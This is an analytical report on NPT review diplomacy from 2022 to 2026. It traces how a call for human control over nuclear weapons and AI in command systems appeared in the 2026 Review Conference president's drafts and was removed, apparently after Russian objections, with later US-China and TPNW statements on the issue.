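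Labels such as "some" therefore don't reliably show how many states they cover. Thirty-one governments had backed the Initiative's package in 2022, and "some" could mean all of them or only a handful. Iran concluded that the qualifiers proved there was no consensus. Rakhmetullin accepted that the revised draft could not win consensus and issued a summary on the chair's sole authority.

Nobody at that meeting asked to change the sentence on AI, although several delegations went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. They argued over deterrence, Ukraine, Iran's nuclear programme and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The sentence on AI was uncontroversial, perhaps because it required little of anyone.

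### How the nuclear-weapon states responded

The Biden administration, at least, was willing to discuss the problem. In March 2023 Alexandra Bell, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that irresponsible use of AI "to inform or support nuclear operations" raised serious concerns. Williams cites this as part of an American attempt to add emerging technologies to the regular consultations among the five nuclear-weapon states. Bell's word "irresponsible" leaves room for uses that Washington considers responsible. Ireland and New Zealand objected to a similar distinction in 2024, when they criticised the chair's draft for seeming to separate responsible nuclear threats from irresponsible ones.

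According to Williams, not all of the five were ready to discuss such sensitive matters, and politics can easily interrupt their consultations. The talks stalled in 2018 after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The war in Ukraine has since made progress even harder. These interruptions weaken the 2022 clause in practice, because a commitment to intensify dialogue can achieve little when the governments are barely speaking.

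China had other priorities on risk reduction. In 2024 its delegate complained that the chair had left out a demand from China's own paper on the subject, which called for an unnamed party, evidently the United States, to stop deploying a global missile defence system. A discussion of nuclear risks among the five nuclear-weapon states could easily turn into an argument about missile defence before it reached AI.

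Disagreement over transparency was a further obstacle. According to the 2024 summary, some nuclear-weapon states held that they decide for themselves how much to disclose, based on "strategic realities" and their national security interests. Iran called it totally unacceptable for the nuclear-weapon states alone to decide this. The Stockholm Initiative's 2025 request for regular reports was bound to conflict with the position of those nuclear-weapon states.

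In February 2024, Williams suggested that the Initiative take up emerging technologies and that the five nuclear-weapon states jointly promise to keep a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions. Fourteen months later, the Initiative devoted a paper to the subject and asked for a similar promise. Williams also warned that the NPT's agenda was already full and that work on technology could distract from disarmament or deepen existing divisions.

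### The 2025 recommendations

The third and last preparatory session, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025, was the best opportunity to turn the new requests into agreed guidance for the Review Conference. Under a decision made in 2000, the third session should try to produce recommendations by consensus. Harold Agyeman of Ghana, who chaired the session, circulated draft recommendations.

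AI came up in the speeches, including in warnings from Thailand and Brazil that the European Leadership Network reported. Paul Watzlavick, the head of the American delegation, instead contrasted American openness about warhead numbers with China's "opaque nuclear weapons build-up".

A separate dispute then ended efforts to agree on Agyeman's recommendations. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) reported in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, citing diplomatic sources, that the parties were close to agreeing on changes to the review process until disputes among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, emerged on the final day. Delegates went to the 2026 conference without agreed guidance on AI or any other substantive subject.

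## Why did the 2026 conference drop its call for human control?

Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, the president of the 2026 Review Conference, included a call for human control over nuclear weapons in his first draft but removed it on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. Russia had objected to the call, and Viet was cutting his text by half to find wording that no party would block, which probably explains the removal. It is unknown whether other nuclear-weapon states also wanted the call removed, because delegates held the last talks in private.

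### The five drafts

Viet had a lot of control over the text. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 18 May that he had decided not to convene the drafting committee because the parties had nominated nobody to chair it. He took comments from the Main Committees, in private consultations and in writing, and then issued each revision himself.

Viet also released his "zero draft" early, on 6 May 2026, in the second of the four weeks, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). In 2022 delegates had seen a full draft only in the last week. Hassan Elbahtimy, a nuclear policy scholar at King's College London, published commentaries on the drafts during the talks.

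The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that Viet's zero draft called for the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The draft also included measures to mitigate the risks of emerging technologies. The United Nations press release *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) names "entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" and "interference in communications and command and control" as two of the risks. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, bases or communication links, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other.

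These passages came close to two of the four requests that the Stockholm Initiative had made in 2025. The zero draft matched the request on human control well but was weaker on interference. The Initiative wanted the nuclear-weapon states to promise not to interfere with each other's command systems, while Viet only listed interference among the risks to mitigate.

| Draft | Wording on human control and technology | What happened to the draft |
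|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Call for human control at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies | The Main Committees proposed a flood of amendments |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Very probably kept the call, since the drafts before and after it had one | The committees commented but could not agree on recommendations |
| Rev.2, 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control"; mitigation of AI risks | Delegates commented on it in plenary, in paragraph order, as far as operative paragraph 14 |
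| Rev.3, 21 May | No human control; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" | Viet asked delegations not to reopen it |
| Rev.4, 22 May | The "risks and benefits" phrase only | Viet never put it forward for adoption |

The call for human control seems to have been fairly safe until Rev.3. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* records that Viet circulated Rev.1 on the evening of 13 May to give the committees a second text to work on before they finished. Rev.2 still contained the call four days later.

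In Rev.3, Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 paragraphs to 7 (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). He replaced the sentence on human control and the reference to AI with the phrase about "risks and benefits", which was one item in a list of possible topics for risk reduction.

The new phrase was much weaker. Other governments could have held a nuclear-weapon state to a call for human control by asking whether any machine in its forces could order a launch. A single meeting would satisfy a reference to discussions, even if the participants talked only about the benefits. Viet also introduced the list with a weak verb, now calling on the five nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures" and adding that no single set of measures suits everyone. After a fortnight in which human control was under consideration, the text was slightly weaker than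 the failed draft of 2022, in which the five would at least have committed themselves to intensify a dialogue that included the implications of emerging technologies.

Viet removed other safeguards in the same revision. Rev.2 had urged the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to set up agreements on notification and data exchange. In a false alarm, lower alert levels would give leaders time to check the warning against the data the states had exchanged.

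Accounts differ on when the call disappeared. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote in InDepthNews (2026) that it was removed in the final version of 22 May, which Rauf calls "CRP.4". This is probably shorthand for NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2/Rev.4, the symbol given for the last draft in the United Nations press release. Elbahtimy places the removal in Rev.3, and is more reliable on this point because the commentary dates from 21 May, before the final version existed. The press release compares only the first and last drafts, so it is consistent with either account.

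### Who supported the call?

The call for human control had broad support. The Arms Control Association reported from the second week that many states backed the zero draft's wording. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those endorsing "some version of the language". Cambodia argued that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. South Korea relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and Mexico wants to ban all such weapons, so support came from both sides of one of the deepest divisions among the non-nuclear-weapon states.

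The versions of the call for human control were not equivalent. The zero draft concerned control over nuclear *weapons*. Sethi and Samudra describe proposals for human control over nuclear *command, control and communications*, which would also cover the software that sorts satellite data and warns of an attack. Cambodia spoke only of the *decision* to use a weapon. A government could support any one of these and have doubts about the others. Delegates seem not to have had to choose between them, since the call disappeared before they reached that point in the plenary.

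Several states asked for stronger wording that would require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure that effective human control is always maintained over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This version would have specified who had to act, which the general call apparently did not. It was also narrower because, like the Stockholm Initiative's 2025 recommendation, it covered only the decision to use the weapons. Several states also complained that the zero draft did not adequately address AI in command systems or how emerging technologies could affect relations between nuclear rivals in a crisis.

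Of the supporters that Sethi and Samudra name, Switzerland and South Korea belong to the Stockholm Initiative. Indonesia was once a member but was no longer listed by July 2023. According to Elbahtimy, Switzerland also helped lead a group of middle powers that pushed throughout the conference for a robust framework on risk reduction. Elbahtimy expected Rev.3 to disappoint the group.

The public debate on Rev.2 adds little about the other members' views. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the afternoon of 18 May, includes statements by six of the Initiative's fourteen current members (Argentina, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain) and by Indonesia, the former member. They spoke about inspections, nuclear energy, Iran and the basing of American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody at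 the meeting mentioned human control, because Viet took the paragraphs in order and the meeting ended at paragraph 14, so these countries' silence does not show that they had lost interest.

The transcript shows that these governments had much else to defend. The Dutch delegate called extended deterrence, the American nuclear umbrella, vital to Dutch security and asked Viet to delete the paragraph about it. Germany argued over the same paragraph and also wanted firmer language on Iran. A delegation can insist on only a few points in the last week of a negotiation, and human control was unlikely to be one of them for American allies.

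### What did Russia object to?

Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra. It could have meant that people already control Russia's nuclear weapons, so a promise would add nothing, or that the subject does not belong in a document about the NPT. The Stockholm Initiative's own caveat about Article VI had made the second argument easier to make.

Russia often used the second kind of argument on 18 May. When other delegations wanted to add a condition to a paragraph on nuclear energy, its delegate replied that any addition would reinterpret the treaty. On Iran, the delegate said that no outcome document had ever named a country over its inspection agreement and there was no need to start now. An objection that the treaty does not cover human control would fit this pattern.

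Russia did not always block passages it called unnecessary. That same afternoon, its delegate questioned why the conference needed a paragraph on the IAEA director general's access to the Security Council, then said Russia could support it as it stood. Viet, the conference president, may therefore have been able to keep the call for human control. But Russia had blocked the entire draft in 2022, and with four days left, Viet had good reason not to risk that happening again.

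### Was Russia alone?

Rauf wrote that Russia "alone had opposed" the language on AI in earlier drafts. His account fits the record, since the other four nuclear-weapon states had made similar pledges in 2022 and 2024.

Rauf's statement covers only the earlier drafts, though. On 19 May, Viet closed the talks to non-governmental organisations and representatives of international bodies, and the United Nations stopped broadcasting them, as Elbahtimy reported that day. Viet dropped the call for human control two days later. Another government could have asked him to do so in that time without any outsider hearing of it.

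Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states acted together. They point out that Mexico had pressed those states for human control in a General Assembly resolution only the previous autumn. In their view, the refusal to accept even a softer version months later shows that those states want to keep the question open "as a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

That is a lot to conclude from their evidence. They name only Russia as an objector and cite no government saying that it wanted to save the issue for later bargaining. It is also hard to see what the United States or China would gain by withholding a promise they had already made to each other.

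Their reading has some indirect support. Elbahtimy thought that many of the changes in Rev.3 were meant to head off objections from the nuclear powers, and the cuts on alert levels and data exchange would have suited more than one of them. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames "intransigence" by all five for the lack of new steps on disarmament. The Trump administration may also have disagreed with the Biden administration on the matter. At the close, the American delegate said that the United States had been prepared to join a consensus on Rev.4, which did not call for human control. This does not show whether it would have refused a text that did.

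More determined supporters might have kept the call for human control in the text for longer. The paragraph on nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which American nuclear weapons are based in allied countries, had far more open opponents. On 18 May the Netherlands, Italy, Poland and Belgium all asked Viet to delete it, and the United States wanted its first sentence removed. But Egypt (for the Arab Group), South Africa, Brazil and Cuba all argued for it that afternoon. Their determined defence is probably why it outlasted the call for human control, surviving in a reduced form in Rev.3, according to Sethi and Samudra, and disappearing only in Rev.4.

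Under a consensus rule, one determined opponent usually prevails over many mild supporters. Many states liked the sentence on human control, but no government is known to have said that it would reject a document without it. By the time they saw that it was gone, they had about a day left, and Viet had announced that the new text would not be read paragraph by paragraph.

Russia's known objection and Viet's need for a short, acceptable text are therefore together enough to explain the removal. The five may have made the decision jointly, but there is little evidence that they did.

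### How did the conference end?

The conference failed over other issues, including Iran. On 22 May Viet announced that he would not put the last draft, Rev.4, forward for adoption. It included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association reported that Viet called this wording "a very important reason" for the impasse, though there were difficulties with more than one section. Diplomats told the association anonymously that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

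The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage, but Viet told reporters, "No one blocked consensus because I understood that there was no consensus." Sethi and Samudra, who quote this remark, blame the parties collectively. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thought that Viet had brought the parties "remarkably close" to an agreement.

The language on human control had already been gone for a day when the dispute over Iran kept the conference from adopting a document that Friday, so the dispute did not cause its removal. If the United States and Iran had found a compromise, the parties might well have adopted a document that mentioned neither AI nor human control. That could have been worse for the supporters than no document, because the nuclear-weapon states could have cited an agreed text that asked them only to discuss risks and benefits. Governments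 can still cite the zero draft as a proposal that many of them supported.

The failure also blocked a proposal that could have been useful to states worried about AI. In Rev.3, Viet proposed that future review conferences hold one session for each nuclear-weapon state, where the other parties would question it about its national report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would collect questions in advance. The sessions were not specifically about technology, but a government could have used its turn to ask what the software in a country's early-warning system does and who checks it. According to InDepthNews, the final version moved these discussions from open to private meetings.

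On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia rejected it, and China objected to picking out parts of a package, so Viet concluded there was no consensus on this either. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

The closing speeches suggest that human control had become a lower priority. According to the United Nations press release, South Korea regretted that the document could not convey even a simple message on North Korea, and Japan praised a joint statement on disarmament education. The press release, which is a summary and not a full record, mentions no delegate who regretted the loss of the call for human control.

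### Where did the demand go next?

Governments that wanted a text on human control already had one from the General Assembly, which had passed its resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025. One of the six sponsors, Kazakhstan, belongs to the Stockholm Initiative. The Assembly can decide by vote, so an objection like Russia's could not remove a paragraph there. The disadvantage is that a resolution can pass without the agreement of the states that own the weapons, whereas all five nuclear-weapon states would have had to accept an NPT outcome.

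The United States and China returned to the subject on their own when President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his statement in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) and noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

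These statements make it somewhat less likely that Washington and Beijing had rejected the principle itself in May. They could still have disliked the setting, since a government may be willing to make a promise to an equal rival but not to nearly 190 other states. The November agreement is also looser than the call in Rev.2, because it covers military decisions in general and "involved" is a lower standard than "control".

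On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons appealed for human control. Russia could not object because it had boycotted their meeting, as had the other eight nuclear-armed countries.
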